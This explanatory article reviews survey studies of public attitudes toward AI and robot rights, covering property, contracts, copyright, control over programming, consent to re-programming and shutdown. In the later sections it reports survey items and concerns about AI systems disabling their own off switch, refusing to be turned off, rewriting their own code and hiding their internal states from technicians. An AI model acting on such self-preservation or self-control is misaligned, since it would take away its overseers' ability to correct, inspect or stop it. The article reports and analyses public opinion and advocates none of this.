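# Public attitudes toward AI ownership, autonomy and rights, as measured in surveys

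## What the surveys ask, and of whom

Survey research on public attitudes toward AI ownership, autonomy and rights is a small field. Researchers mainly ask which powers and protections, if any, people would give to AI systems, both software and robots. These include owning property, controlling their own programming, choosing work and getting paid for it, keeping information private, and holding any legal right at all. Such surveys date back to at least 2018 and have nearly always been conducted online, mostly in the United States.

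People's views on AI rights vary with the right in question, so they don't fit neatly into treating AI as either a tool or a person. In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020) asked 1,270 American users of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, about 11 rights that future AI programs and robots might have. On a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), a right to hold assets averaged -0.98, while a right against cruel treatment and punishment averaged +0.17. These answers are compatible, since a person can oppose cruelty to something without thinking it should own property, as many people do with dogs.

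### Where the question came from

*Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* (2022), a survey paper by Maartje de Graaf, Frank Hindriks and Koen Hindriks, recounts how the European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs suggested in 2016 that the most sophisticated autonomous robots could have "the status of electronic persons with specific rights and obligations". The practical worry was that if a robot learned from experience and then injured someone, nobody might be able to trace its decision back to a human being. Members of the Parliament received this explanation before they voted on a resolution on 16 February 2017. The final report instead proposed "a specific legal status" for sufficiently autonomous robots. Lima and colleagues attribute the rewording to criticism from experts. A coalition of politicians, robotics researchers, industry leaders and specialists in health, law and ethics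 objected to the new phrase too, in an open letter.

Supporters thought that giving robots some legal status could fill the gap in responsibility. Opponents replied that people would use the robot to escape liability, and that a court would have no good way to punish the robot.

Also in 2017, Saudi Arabia gave honorary citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot made by Hanson Robotics. Because of this, Lima and colleagues included a right to a nationality in the list of rights on their questionnaire.

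Most of this argument took place among lawyers, philosophers and officials, and the survey researchers wanted to include everyone else. Lima and colleagues held that lawmakers need to know how the public will react before they change the law. Katz and Mays (2024) introduced the Robot Rights and Responsibilities Scale (the RRR scale), which they developed with James Cummings. They argued that public attitudes should carry weight because no agreed legal or moral rule has been imposed from above. The Sentience Institute, a US nonprofit that studies how people come to extend moral concern to new kinds of beings, wanted to check researchers' predictions about public opinion. If the public turned out to be unexpectedly hostile, that would be a reason to put more effort into finding out why.

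*Living with Robots* (Mays, Lei and Katz, 2020) drew on two online surveys, one of 1,158 people in May and June 2018 and one of 2,254 people in February and March 2019. Both included a measure of "robot rights" among questions about liking robots, fearing them and seeing them as similar to humans. Studies from 2020 onward added the practice of asking about a long list of rights one by one. Lima and colleagues' paper and *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* were each presented as the first study of its kind, which is true only if the earlier "robot rights" measure is set aside.

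### Four things that one question can mix

A person who agrees that "robots should have rights" may mean any of several things, and it helps to distinguish four of them before looking at any percentages.

Moral concern is the view that an entity's treatment matters for its own sake, whether or not it has legal rights. Philosophers call being on the receiving end of such concern "patiency". *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy* (2021), a study of how people regard social robots, contrasts patiency with moral agency, the capacity to be and do good or bad. A specific legal right is an entitlement to one thing, such as entering contracts. Legal personhood is the status of being able to hold rights and duties in law. Companies have it, and so does the Whanganui River in New Zealand. Legal persons do not all have the same rights; children, for example, cannot vote. The practical power to act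 alone is what an entity can do without anyone's approval, regardless of the law.

A pet dog and a company are nearly opposite on these counts. Nearly everyone thinks it matters how people treat the dog, and many countries have laws against cruelty to it. The dog acts on its own, but it is not a legal person. It cannot own property, and if a driver injures it, the owner is the one who sues. The company owns buildings, signs contracts and goes to court, but it can act only through people, and nobody worries about its feelings.

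AI systems can combine these features in other ways. Software already bids in online auctions without a person approving each bid, for example. It holds no rights, and the user's contract is with the service provider.

Someone can support a robot's right to protection from cruelty for the sake of other people, while thinking that the robot itself does not matter at all. Lima and colleagues took this right from the robot ethicist Kate Darling, who adapted Kant's argument about animals to suggest that people who get used to cruelty toward a lifelike machine may go on to be cruel to one another.

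The questionnaires do not always distinguish between these meanings. One statement in the RRR scale is "Robots should be able to decide for themselves when they get turned off." A respondent who agrees may want a law that forbids owners to turn off their robots, or may be picturing a vacuum cleaner that shuts itself down when it has finished the floor. One version of the assets question used by Lima and colleagues was worded "assets can be possessed by robots", which a respondent could take literally as a claim about what the law already permits.

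The word "autonomy" is especially ambiguous. As *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* explains, ethicists normally use it to mean a meaningful ability to make choices about one's own life, while roboticists mean that a machine makes decisions without a person involved. A device like a thermostat could be autonomous in a loose version of the roboticists' sense, but not in the ethicists'. If a survey mentions "fully autonomous robots" without defining the term, respondents have to choose a meaning themselves.

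### The four questionnaires

Most of the evidence on specific rights comes from four surveys. In the table, AIMS stands for the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey, which the Sentience Institute has run since 2021.

| Instrument | Date | Respondents | Content | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima and colleagues | Published 2020 | 1,270 US users of Mechanical Turk; a check sample of 164 US residents | 11 rights | Five points, disagree to agree |
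| *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* | April 2020 (US); May 2021 (Europe and Asia) | 200 in the US, 97 in Europe, 142 in Asia | 20 rights, plus reasons for granting them | Seven points, oppose to favor |
| AIMS survey | November–December 2021; two surveys in 2023 | 1,232 US adults in 2021; 1,169 and 1,099 in 2023 | Moral concern, sentience, rights | Grades of agreement, plus "no opinion" |
| RRR scale | Presented 2022, published 2024 | Size not listed in the scale's database entry | 19 statements on rights, 5 on responsibilities, 6 on capabilities | Seven points |

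The study by Lima and colleagues was both a survey and an experiment. Each participant rated 11 rights in random order: suing and being sued, holding assets, entering contracts, copyright, free speech, nationality, choosing an occupation, pay, privacy, life, and freedom from cruel treatment. Participants were randomly assigned to read about either robots or "AI programs", and the text either did or did not describe them as fully autonomous. Each statement also appeared in one of three randomly chosen phrasings. The indirect phrasing made the AI the object ("No one should be able to turn off or kill AI programs"), the direct phrasing made it the subject, and the explicit phrasing added the word "right".

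The two averages for assets and cruelty come from this first round. Participants then read six to nine short cards about who can hold rights in law, answered a question to show that they had read them, and rated the 11 rights again. The researchers excluded people who failed the reading check more than once, responses from duplicate internet addresses, and anyone who spent over five minutes on the cards, because they might have looked things up. The remaining participants were fairly young and leaned liberal. Only 3 percent were in the oldest age group, and 48 percent called themselves liberal, compared with 28 percent conservative. For comparison, the research firm Qualtrics supplied the second, much smaller sample, chosen to match the US population in gender, age and region.

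*Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* adapted its list of 20 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the international human rights covenants, corporate law and a draft declaration on animal rights. The right to food became a right to energy, health became updates and maintenance, education became new capabilities, and reproduction became copying. Killing became being "terminated indefinitely", because a robot that is only switched off can be switched on again. These changes are sensible, but a respondent who favors a right to updates may be thinking of good maintenance, as when people say a car ought to have its oil changed.

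Every item began "Robots should have the right to", whereas Lima and colleagues used the word "right" in only one of their three phrasings. Respondents also judged how convincing 21 reasons for granting rights were, such as a robot's ability to feel pain, and said what capabilities they expected future robots to have.

An earlier paper by de Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks, also titled *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?*, reported on the 200 Americans alone. For the 2022 paper, the team then added 172 people in the European Union and 200 in Asia, and gave them a fill-in-the-blank English test. The team excluded 72 of the Europeans and 19 of the Asian group because of the test, and another 39 of the Asian group because they had grown up in Europe or the United States. In the final data, "Asia" means mainly China, South Korea and Singapore, and "Europe" means mainly Italy, Spain and Germany. Both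 groups consist of people with good English who take paid surveys.

For the AIMS survey, the Sentience Institute worked with the polling company Ipsos to recruit a nationally representative sample of US adults. The institute publicly registered its hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it harder to search for a striking result afterward. The first wave ran from November to 31 December 2021. In 2023 the institute repeated the main survey and added a supplementary one. Some questions stayed the same, so AIMS can measure change over time. The survey covers more than rights, and it defines sentience for respondents as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering.

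Other researchers can reuse the RRR scale, so its wording matters more here than any one set of answers. *Robot's Rights and Responsibilities Scale*, in the Human–Robot Interaction (HRI) Scale Database, reprints all 30 statements. The rights go well beyond those on the other lists and include joining a trade union, serving on a jury, marrying another robot, and having some free time. The responsibilities include honesty and respect for human life, and the capabilities concern whether it is acceptable to build robots that outdo people in strength, speed or eyesight. Mays, Cummings and Katz grouped the statements this way using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which questions people tend to answer alike.

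The scale's fieldwork is harder to date. Mays's curriculum vitae (2024) lists a 2022 conference paper on its "development and validation" under an earlier name, the Perceived Robot Rights Entitlement scale, so the original answers probably date from 2022 or earlier. That would be before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The database doesn't give the number of respondents, but its reviewers marked the study down on a guideline of ten people per statement in the initial set.

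### Reading the numbers

Three kinds of figure turn up again and again in this research, and each hides something.

A mean stance is the average of answers on a five-point scale that runs from -2 (strongly disagree) through 0 to +2 (strongly agree). If two out of ten people strongly disagree, three somewhat disagree, two take neither side, two somewhat agree and one strongly agrees, their scores add up to -3 and the mean stance is -0.3. The mean is also -0.3 if three out of ten people somewhat disagree and seven take neither side, although nobody in this second group agrees and three people in the first group do. The mean measures the balance of opinion, not how divided people are. Comparing it with an average from a seven-point scale also requires care, because 3.5 is above the middle of a scale from 1 to 5 but below the middle of a scale from 1 to 7.

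The share agreeing is easier to grasp, but it depends on who is included. The Sentience Institute adds together those who somewhat agree, agree and strongly agree, and leaves people with no opinion out of the total. If 36 of 100 respondents agree to some degree, 44 disagree and 20 have no opinion, this method puts agreement at 36 out of 80, or 45 percent, compared with 36 percent of all respondents. The gap can be large on a subject that many people have never thought about. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees "45 percent agree" will tend to picture 45 people in every 100. The method also gives "somewhat agree" the same weight as "strongly agree".

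Hedges' g measures the size of a difference between two averages. It is the difference divided by the standard deviation (roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average), with a small correction that hardly matters in samples of several hundred. If one group reads a gentle wording and averages -0.5, another reads a blunt wording and averages -0.8, and the standard deviation in both is 1.2, then the difference is 0.3 and g is 0.3 divided by 1.2, or 0.25. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium, but Lima and colleagues set their threshold for a moderate effect at 0.3.

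Even with a g of 0.25, the two groups' answers are much alike. If the answers followed a bell curve and one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had read the gentle wording would be the more favorable about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if the wording had no effect. With more than a thousand respondents, a difference of that size will easily be statistically significant, which means only that it is unlikely to be due to chance in who answered.

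## Owning property, making contracts and holding copyright

Ownership is a bundle of legal powers that usually go together. A bakery owner can keep the money her business earns, sign a lease, sue a supplier who delivers spoiled flour, and stop other people from printing copies of her recipe book. Surveys about AI have separate questions on holding assets, entering contracts, suing and being sued, and holding rights in what one creates.

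The law also separates these rights. In many countries a child can inherit a house but can't sign a binding contract to sell it. Companies have only the powers the law gives them. *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* quotes US Chief Justice John Marshall, who wrote in 1819 that a corporation "possesses only those properties which the charter of its creation confers upon it". A legislature could likewise give an AI system the right to hold money and no other rights.

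Some of these powers are of little use on their own, though. When an AI assistant books a hotel room today, the hotel's contract is with the person using the assistant. If the contract were with the assistant itself, and the assistant had no money, the hotel could not collect payment. Someone who won a lawsuit against the assistant could not collect damages either. Anyone who wants AI systems to make contracts or pay damages therefore has a reason to let them own property.

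### How Americans answered in 2020

Respondents to the 2020 survey by Lima and colleagues opposed all four rights, but opposed copyright much less than the others. The table shows their mean stances, on the scale from -2 to +2, before they had read anything about legal personhood. It also shows what each right would change in practice, based on the researchers' reasons for including it.

| Power | Mean stance | What it would change |
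|---|---|---|
| Holding assets | -0.98 | A court could fine an AI system, as it fines a company |
| Entering contracts | -0.86 | A user could make an agreement with the AI system instead of with its maker or owner |
| Suing and being sued | -0.83 | An injured person could claim damages from the AI system itself |
| Copyright | -0.39 | An AI system could hold the rights in music or pictures it makes |

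The contracts average is missing its minus sign in the paper's text. This must be a misprint, because the same passage describes participants as mostly opposed and reports that the average later rose by 0.292 to -0.566, so it started at about -0.86.

Holding assets had the lowest average of all 11 rights. The right to life was only 0.02 higher, at -0.96, a difference equivalent to two in every hundred people moving their answer by one step. Copyright was 0.59 higher than holding assets, equivalent to 59 in every hundred people moving by one step.

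A second study found almost the same average for assets. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), researchers at KAIST and two other South Korean institutions recruited 3,315 Americans through Mechanical Turk. They assigned some participants to judge a human and others to judge an AI program or a robot. Those assigned a machine said whether it should be able to hold assets, and their answers averaged -0.96.

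The standard deviation of these answers was 1.16, which gives an idea of how divided people were. For example, if 43 out of 100 people gave the most negative answer, 28 the next, 14 the middle one, 12 a mildly favorable one and 3 the most favorable, the average would be -0.96 and the standard deviation 1.15. Other distributions would fit too, but with an average close to -1, about one in seven people could easily be willing to let a machine own things.

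Both averages come from the same website, so their closeness shows that Mechanical Turk users answer consistently, but it is weaker evidence about other Americans. Lima and colleagues compared the spread of answers among these users with the spread in their smaller sample from Qualtrics, using a measure that is 1 when two sets of answers match and 0 when they don't overlap. For assets, it was 0.749, the lowest of the 11 rights, so about a quarter of the answers in one sample would have to change for the two to match. Some of this difference may be due to layout, since the survey looked different on the two platforms. The KAIST researchers repeated their study with a demographically representative sample of 244 people and reported that it supported their main findings.

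*Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* asked respondents in the United States, Europe and Asia whether robots should have the right to "own property" and, separately, to "enter into contracts". Respondents were less willing to grant robots a right to property than a right to energy or updates. The paper reports agreement of about 80 percent for a group of items that includes energy, updates, processing data and freedom from abuse.

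The study's factor analysis grouped property with voting, standing for election and fair wages, and put energy and updates in a separate group. So respondents who were relatively open to robots voting were probably also relatively open to robots owning property. People seem to associate property with being a member of society, and to see energy as something a machine needs to run.

Answers about lawsuits are harder to interpret because the question combines two issues. One version that Lima and colleagues used was about being able to "sue and be sued by robots for injuries and damages". Someone might want to be able to sue a delivery robot that knocked her over, but find it absurd that the robot could sue her for damaging it. She can give only one answer, so the average of -0.83 could reflect firm opposition to robots as plaintiffs and much milder opposition to robots as defendants.

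Respondents were slightly more willing to let AI programs, rather than robots, sue and be sued (g = 0.18). Support was also slightly higher when the text described the AI system as fully autonomous (g = 0.14). Both differences are below the usual threshold for a small effect (g = 0.2).

On lawsuits, the RRR scale covers robots only as plaintiffs. One of its statements, as listed in the HRI Scale Database, is "Robots should be allowed to sue anyone who commits crimes against them." The legal researchers Martínez and Winter asked US adults whether a sentient AI, if one existed, should have standing, which is the right to bring a case to court. According to *Should Robots Have Standing?*, an editorial that introduced a collection of papers on the subject, only about a third were likely to endorse personhood and standing for it, even though sentience should make the case for standing much stronger,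 since a sentient AI could be harmed in ways that matter to it.

### A fund for victims or a rich machine

Legal scholars who proposed letting AI systems own assets mostly wanted those assets to be available to compensate people the systems harmed. Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, quotes the European Parliament committee's report, which raised the possibility of electronic persons "responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Lima and colleagues included the right to hold assets because of a similar proposal in Jacob Turner's book *Robot Rules* (2018), under which courts could punish an AI system with fines, as they do companies.

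Companies are the usual precedent for letting AI systems own property and make contracts. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* describes how lawmakers created corporate personhood to assign responsibility to complex human structures. On this view, legal personhood for an AI system doesn't depend on whether it has feelings.

Suppose a hospital buys a surgical robot that operates without supervision. The hospital and the manufacturer each pay into a fund that belongs to the robot but is used only to compensate people it injures. The robot then injures a patient, and nobody can work out whether the designers, the people who trained it or the hospital staff were at fault. The patient sues the robot, and the court orders payment from the fund without requiring her to prove that any particular person was careless.

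The robot's account may not hold enough to compensate the patient. If it contains $500,000 and her injuries cost her $2 million, she recovers a quarter of her loss, unless the hospital or the manufacturer must pay the rest. Critics warn that people would use AI systems to escape liability in this way. A law could keep the companies liable for the remainder or require a large minimum balance. It could also require the hospital to buy insurance, which would pay the patient without the robot owning anything. A person can therefore care a great deal about victims and still see no need for robots to have assets.

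An online survey respondent who reads the statement "assets can be possessed by robots" may imagine a robot that owns stocks or outbids her for a house, rather than the compensation fund. The statement fits both interpretations equally well.

The questionnaires did little to steer people toward the fund. Lima and colleagues explained the link to fines in their paper, but respondents first rated the statement without that explanation. *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* took its property item from Article 17 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which concerns people's right to own things. The paper does mention that courts might hesitate to impose liabilities on a robot that couldn't control money, but it gives this as the reason for including fair wages, and respondents saw neither this argument nor Article 17.

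*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* came closest to testing the idea of a fund, because it asked about assets and punishment together. Participants first answered questions, in random order, about whether the machine should hold assets and have some physical independence, and whether punishing it would reform it, deter it or satisfy the wish for retribution. They then read a story, set in medicine or war, in which the machine or human did harm, and rated how responsible that machine or human was and how much punishment it deserved.

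Participants wanted to punish AI programs and robots, though less than they wanted to punish humans. The desire to punish averaged 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for humans on a four-point scale, apparently scored from 0 to 3. Yet participants had just opposed letting machines own anything that a court could take away. The researchers call this a contradiction in people's moral judgments.

Participants who were keener to punish machines were only slightly more willing to grant them assets. The correlation was 0.11, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives 0.012, so differences in the wish to punish account for only about 1 percent of the differences in answers about assets. If participants had thought of assets as money for a guilty machine to pay penalties with, the relationship should have been noticeably stronger.

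This suggests that the assets question mainly measured how people feel about machines owning things, rather than what they think of compensation funds. However, participants answered it before they read about anyone getting hurt, and they might have connected assets with compensation if the story had come first. The experiment by Lima and colleagues offers some support for this interpretation, because reading about companies and other non-human holders of rights reduced opposition to AI assets, though it didn't reverse it. People who already had the company model in mind would have learned little from that information.

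The low correlation also makes the supposed contradiction less convincing. Courts deal with punishment and compensation under different laws. A person can want the authorities to dismantle a dangerous robot and the manufacturer to pay the victim, neither of which requires the robot to own money. On average, participants thought that machines could learn from their wrongful actions (+0.55) but doubted that punishment would deter them (-0.75) or satisfy retribution (-0.89). Many may have taken "punishing" an AI system to mean something like retraining it or switching it off.

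A clearer survey question would first tell respondents who pays into the fund, who can take money out, and whether the manufacturer is still liable when the fund is empty. If people accepted such a fund but still rejected a general right to hold assets, the -0.98 would have little bearing on the legal proposal that inspired the original question.

### Why copyright meets less resistance

Copyright had a mean stance of -0.39, the same as freedom of speech after rounding. Both rights concern things that AI systems were already producing in 2020, and a machine that had made a painting was much easier to picture than one that owned a house. Lima and colleagues mention programs that composed music, painted and generated pictures of faces, an AI-made portrait that sold for $432,000, and the growing role of AI in writing the news.

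Copyright also involves both credit and money. A newspaper reporter gets the byline, while the newspaper often owns the copyright and decides who may reprint the article. A respondent who supports copyright for AI may only mean that people shouldn't pass off a machine's painting as their own. The average for pay for work lends this some support, since at -0.80 it was about twice as far below the midpoint as the average for copyright. If respondents had thought of copyright as income for machines, they would probably have rejected it about as firmly as wages.

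Researchers could check this explanation with the RRR scale, which has separate statements on credit and income. One statement is that robots should be allowed "to obtain copyrights or patents for their creative or scientific productions". Another is that robots should receive the payment for any creations "that they sell". If the same people agreed more with the first than with the second, that would suggest that they care more about credit than income. The HRI Scale Database gives the wording of both statements but no averages. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, because selling creations involves making contracts, and someone who objects to robots doing that may find it odd to be asked who gets the money.

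Many respondents may also have been unsure what they were being asked. One version of the statement was "Robots should have the rights granted under copyright law", and few people could list those rights. Unsure respondents may well choose "neither agree nor disagree", which pulls the average toward zero. The milder average for copyright may therefore reflect confusion as much as openness to the idea.

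For this reason, Lima and colleagues seem too optimistic when they name copyright among the rights that the public might support soon. Views shifted most among respondents who had read about non-human holders of rights, but even their average only reached -0.03, which is neutral at best. These respondents answered minutes after reading material that the researchers describe as somewhat supportive of AI rights.

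These answers are also old for a question about AI art. In 2020 few people had used a program that could paint or write on request. Many now have, and artists and authors have sued AI companies for training models on their work without permission. The 2020 average doesn't show whether respondents today would be more willing to credit AI systems, having seen what they can do, or less willing, because they think the systems' abilities come from human artists' work.

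Patents raise a related problem because a patent's inventor and its owner can be different. An engineer is named as the inventor, for example, but her employer usually owns the patent. Lima and colleagues note that the British and European patent offices had rejected two patents for inventions credited to an AI system because the inventor wasn't human. Someone could believe that an AI system invented a new food container and that the company that ran the system should own the patent. The RRR statement covers only whether robots should be able to obtain patents, so this person would have to disagree with it, and the survey wouldn't record their view about who invented the container.

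Rejecting copyright for AI systems also leaves open who should have it instead. It could go to the person who typed the request or the company that built the system, or the work could be free for everyone to use. In many cases the person and the AI system take turns revising a draft until nobody can say who contributed what. The copyright statements in these surveys cover only whether the machine should hold the rights, so lawmakers can't use the score of -0.39 to learn how the public would divide them among people.

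### AI as the thing owned

In practice, a person or company nearly always owns an AI system. The system could in principle own property while being owned itself, just as a company owns its offices and shareholders own the company. The surgical robot in the example could own its compensation account and still belong to the hospital. The hospital would then have a great deal of influence over the account, which is one more reason to worry about who would really benefit.

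People's views on whether an AI system belongs to someone may depend on what the system has done. In experiments from 2026, people more often judged that created agents belonged to their inventors when the agents caused harm than when they did good. This is odd if ownership means the right to use or sell something, because an agent that does good is more valuable. People's judgments about ownership also didn't closely match their judgments about what rights the inventors had over the agents.

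One explanation is that people use the language of ownership to say who is responsible for something. When a dog bites a child, people ask whose dog it is to find out who is responsible. Responsibility doesn't require ownership, since a parent may have to pay for a window her son breaks even though she doesn't own him. If participants were thinking this way, "this agent belongs to its inventor" would mean roughly "the inventor should deal with this", and would imply little about whether the inventor may copy, sell or delete the agent.

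The 2021 punishment study fits this explanation, although it measured responsibility, not ownership. After reading about the harm, participants also held others connected to the machine, such as its manufacturer and its supervisor, responsible to a similar degree. When the machine was fully autonomous, they blamed the supervisor less and the others more. They still wanted a human to answer for the harm, and looked to people involved earlier in building the machine and putting it to use.

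## Control over an AI's programming, shutdown and private information

A law that let AI systems own things would not settle who may rewrite their software, switch them off or examine their inner workings. Similarly, a company can own its offices and sue its suppliers even though its shareholders can change its rules or close it down. Researchers have also asked the public about these powers over AI systems.

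Most respondents don't want AI systems to control their own programming, shutdown or private information. Opinion is most evenly split on re-programming an AI system without its consent. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that 45.2 percent of Americans with an opinion in 2023 thought it wrong to re-program a sentient AI without its consent. But Americans surveyed that year also supported human control of AI.

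### Acting alone and having authority over oneself

A driverless taxi brakes and chooses its lane on its own, but the company that runs it decides when to install new software and when to take the car off the road. The taxi is autonomous in the roboticists' sense but has no authority over itself. A hospital patient can be in the opposite position, needing help to eat and wash but still able to refuse an operation.

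Machines can also act without supervision to different degrees. *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* distinguishes autonomy from automation, using a definition from the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. An autonomous system can devise different courses of action and choose among them based on its understanding of the situation. By this standard, a washing machine running through its cycle is only automated, while a driverless taxi that plans a route around an accident is autonomous, even though it has no control over its own software.

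When Lima and colleagues described AI programs and robots as fully autonomous, participants were only slightly more open to giving them rights (g = 0.10). Perhaps people don't think working unsupervised entitles a machine to more authority. Or perhaps the description added little, because a robot that might choose a job or hold a nationality already sounds independent.

Some people seem to take the phrase "act on their own" to mean that robots have a will of their own, which is more than an engineer would mean by it and close to what ethicists mean by autonomy. One of the reasons for granting rights in *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* was that robots could make decisions independently and act on their own. In the factor analysis, this reason grouped with feelings, pain and conscience, not with learning, language and moving around. The researchers thought it looked out of place there, but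 it fits well enough if respondents had a will in mind.

An AI with its own goals can also sound dangerous. In the supplementary AIMS survey of May to July 2023, respondents rated large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, from 0 to 100 on several capacities. The averages were 41.6 for deciding their own goals, 42.8 for having their own motivations and 44.1 for seeking power. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, found that these three ratings tended to rise and fall together. Ratings for "controlling themselves" moved mainly with those for being rational and friendly, so people probably read it as self-restraint. People who associate an AI having its own goals with seeking power may oppose giving it control over its programming out of fear, regardless of what they think it deserves.

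The RRR scale has the most detailed set of statements about a robot's authority over itself. The table gives their wording from the HRI Scale Database and applies each to a robot that looks after an elderly man at home.

| Robots should... | What the care robot could do |
|---|---|
| "have full access to and control over their own programming and source code" | Read its code and rewrite it without asking the manufacturer |
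| "have a say in any programming changes or software updates for themselves" | Object to an update, although someone else might overrule it |
| "be able to decide whether they want to make improvements to their programming" | Turn down a new skill, or add one |
| "be able to decide for themselves when they get turned off" | Keep running when the family wants it off |
| decide "how much access people have to their internal mental states and processing" | Stop a technician from finding out why it gave the wrong pills |

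The database lists no averages for these statements, so they show how control can be divided but not how many people would accept each part. The statements describe very different amounts of control. Having a say could mean only being asked for an opinion, while full control over the source code would let the robot delete whatever makes it obey the family. The source code statement also combines reading the code with changing it, and a respondent might accept only the reading, just as patients can usually see their medical records but can't edit them.

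The word "programming" also describes some AI systems poorly. A language model's behavior depends mostly on billions of numbers that its makers adjust by training it. They can change that behavior with more training and leave the source code as it is, so a right to control only the code might give the model little protection.

All five statements belong to the scale's rights group, which also includes voting and serving on juries, rather than its capabilities group. People's views on how capable a robot may be are therefore a poor guide to how much authority they would give it.

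### Receiving updates, deciding on them and consenting to them

Most people think that a dog should get its vaccinations, but hardly anyone thinks that the dog should decide about them or that the vet does wrong by vaccinating it without its consent. People think that a healthy adult should be able to get a vaccine too, but that the decision is hers and that a doctor who injects her against her will does wrong.

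Surveys include three kinds of claim about robots that sound alike: that robots should receive updates, that they should decide on updates, and that changing them without their consent is wrong. If a care robot refused a security update, someone who agreed only with the first claim would install it anyway.

Support is strongest for receiving updates. *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* placed the right to updates and maintenance in a group of six mostly technical rights, which also included access to energy. Support for this group averaged 5.02 on the scale from 1 to 7, about a point above the midpoint. Support averaged 3.47 for a group of 13 social and political rights, which included a robot's right to make decisions for itself.

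The paper's figure of about 80 percent agreement with the technical rights probably doesn't come from counting who agreed with each right. The researchers sorted respondents into three clusters based on their answers. The two clusters that favored the technical rights on average contained 344 of the 437 people sorted, or 79 percent. If that is the source of the figure, some people in those two clusters may have opposed a right to updates, and some in the third may have supported it.

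The researchers acknowledge that respondents may have read the technical rights as operational requirements. A person who read them this way could strongly favor a "right" to updates without thinking that the robot matters at all. Freedom from abuse also fell into the technical group, and the researchers suggest that respondents may have thought of abusing a robot as damaging someone else's property.

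The right to make decisions falls in the social and political group, but less clearly than voting does. In a factor analysis, an item's loading on a group measures how closely answers to that item follow the group's common pattern. A loading near 1 means they follow it closely, and one near 0 means they hardly follow it. Making decisions had a loading of 0.60 on the social and political group and 0.28 on the technical group, while voting had loadings of 0.99 and -0.23.

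The wording may explain this. The researchers took the right to self-determination from an international human rights covenant and reworded it as the right to "make decisions for itself" to be more concrete. A robot vacuum that chooses which room to clean first makes decisions for itself, and few owners would mind. Some respondents probably pictured something like that, while others pictured a robot that controls its own life. The average of 3.47 covers 13 rights, so it doesn't show how people felt about this right overall.

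Two other rights in the study concern a robot's control over what it is. A right to "evolve and develop new capabilities over time" fell into the technical group, and a right to copy itself fell into the social and political one. Respondents may have assumed that new capabilities would make a robot more useful to its owner. Copying creates more robots, and people may want to decide for themselves how many there are. But a robot could develop capabilities that its owner never wanted, and the wording leaves open who would choose them.

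In the main AIMS survey of April and May 2023, 45.2 percent of respondents with an opinion agreed that re-programming sentient AI systems without their consent is wrong. The answer scale had no midpoint, so the other 54.8 percent disagreed. The average answer had not changed significantly since late 2021, although ChatGPT came out in between. In the 2023 supplement, 29.7 percent agreed with a version of the statement that covered all AI systems, not just sentient ones.

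In the same main survey, 65.1 percent agreed that physically damaging sentient AI systems without their consent is wrong, about 20 percentage points more than for re-programming. This is a little surprising, since re-programming could replace a robot's personality entirely, while a broken arm would leave it unchanged.

The difference may come from the word "damaging", since damage is usually bad with or without consent. If both statements left out "without their consent", "physically damaging sentient robots is wrong" would still sound plausible, but "re-programming sentient robots is wrong" would sound strange, because re-programming might fix a fault, teach a language or erase a memory. Someone who objects to re-programming therefore has to care about consent in particular, so the 45.2 percent who objected to it are better evidence of support for an AI's authority over itself than the 65.1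 percent who objected to damage.

Anthis and colleagues similarly found that 49.2 percent supported a global ban on using sentient AI systems in medical experiments without their consent. Roughly half of those with an opinion seem to think that a sentient AI's consent should count when the harm is less obvious than physical damage.

People who disagreed with the re-programming statement may have had different reasons. Some may think humans should be free to change any machine. Others may think an AI system can't give consent, even if it is sentient, so re-programming it without consent is no more wrong than vaccinating a dog without consent. Some may have pictured a helpful repair. Agreeing with the statement also doesn't necessarily mean supporting a law against re-programming, since people think many things are wrong, such as breaking a promise to a friend, without wanting them to be illegal.

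The 80 percent and 45.2 percent figures come from different samples and different questions, so they are not points on a single scale of support for robot self-determination. Someone who thinks that robots should get regular updates and that their owners may install whatever they like would count toward the 80 percent but would disagree with the statement about consent.

### Turning an AI system off

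In the 2020 survey by Lima and colleagues, support for a right to life averaged -0.96, nearly as low as support for the right to hold assets. Reading the cards about who can hold legal rights raised the average to -0.67, still well below neutral.

Lima and colleagues had two concerns in mind when they included the right to life: that people find it hard to switch off social robots because the robots seem alive to them, and that an AI system might disable its own off switch, a problem computer scientists were already studying. Someone who pities robots might support the right, while someone worried about runaway machines would have good reason to oppose it, and the average response doesn't distinguish between these concerns.

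Respondents were more negative when the statement read "No one should be able to turn off or kill robots" than with either of the other two phrasings (g of at least 0.21). This is unusual, because for most of the rights respondents were more favorable when the robot was the object of the sentence. This wording would bar everyone from turning a robot off, including its owner and a firefighter at the scene of an accident. It also treats turning off and killing as much the same thing.

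A person may feel differently about the family switching off the care robot while they are on vacation, erasing its memory and giving it to a neighbor, or having it scrapped. Software adds a complication, because a company might delete one copy of a program while a thousand identical copies keep running, and people would have to decide whether anything has died.

The survey items differ in which kinds of shutdown they would forbid. "No one should be able to turn off or kill robots" rules out both switching the robot off during the vacation and scrapping it. Under the RRR statement, the robot could choose when it is turned off, so the family could switch it off if the robot agreed. *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* includes a right "not to be terminated indefinitely", which would allow the vacation shutdown but forbid scrapping. Erasing the robot's memory is harder to classify, because the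 machine would still work but would lose everything it had learned about the old man.

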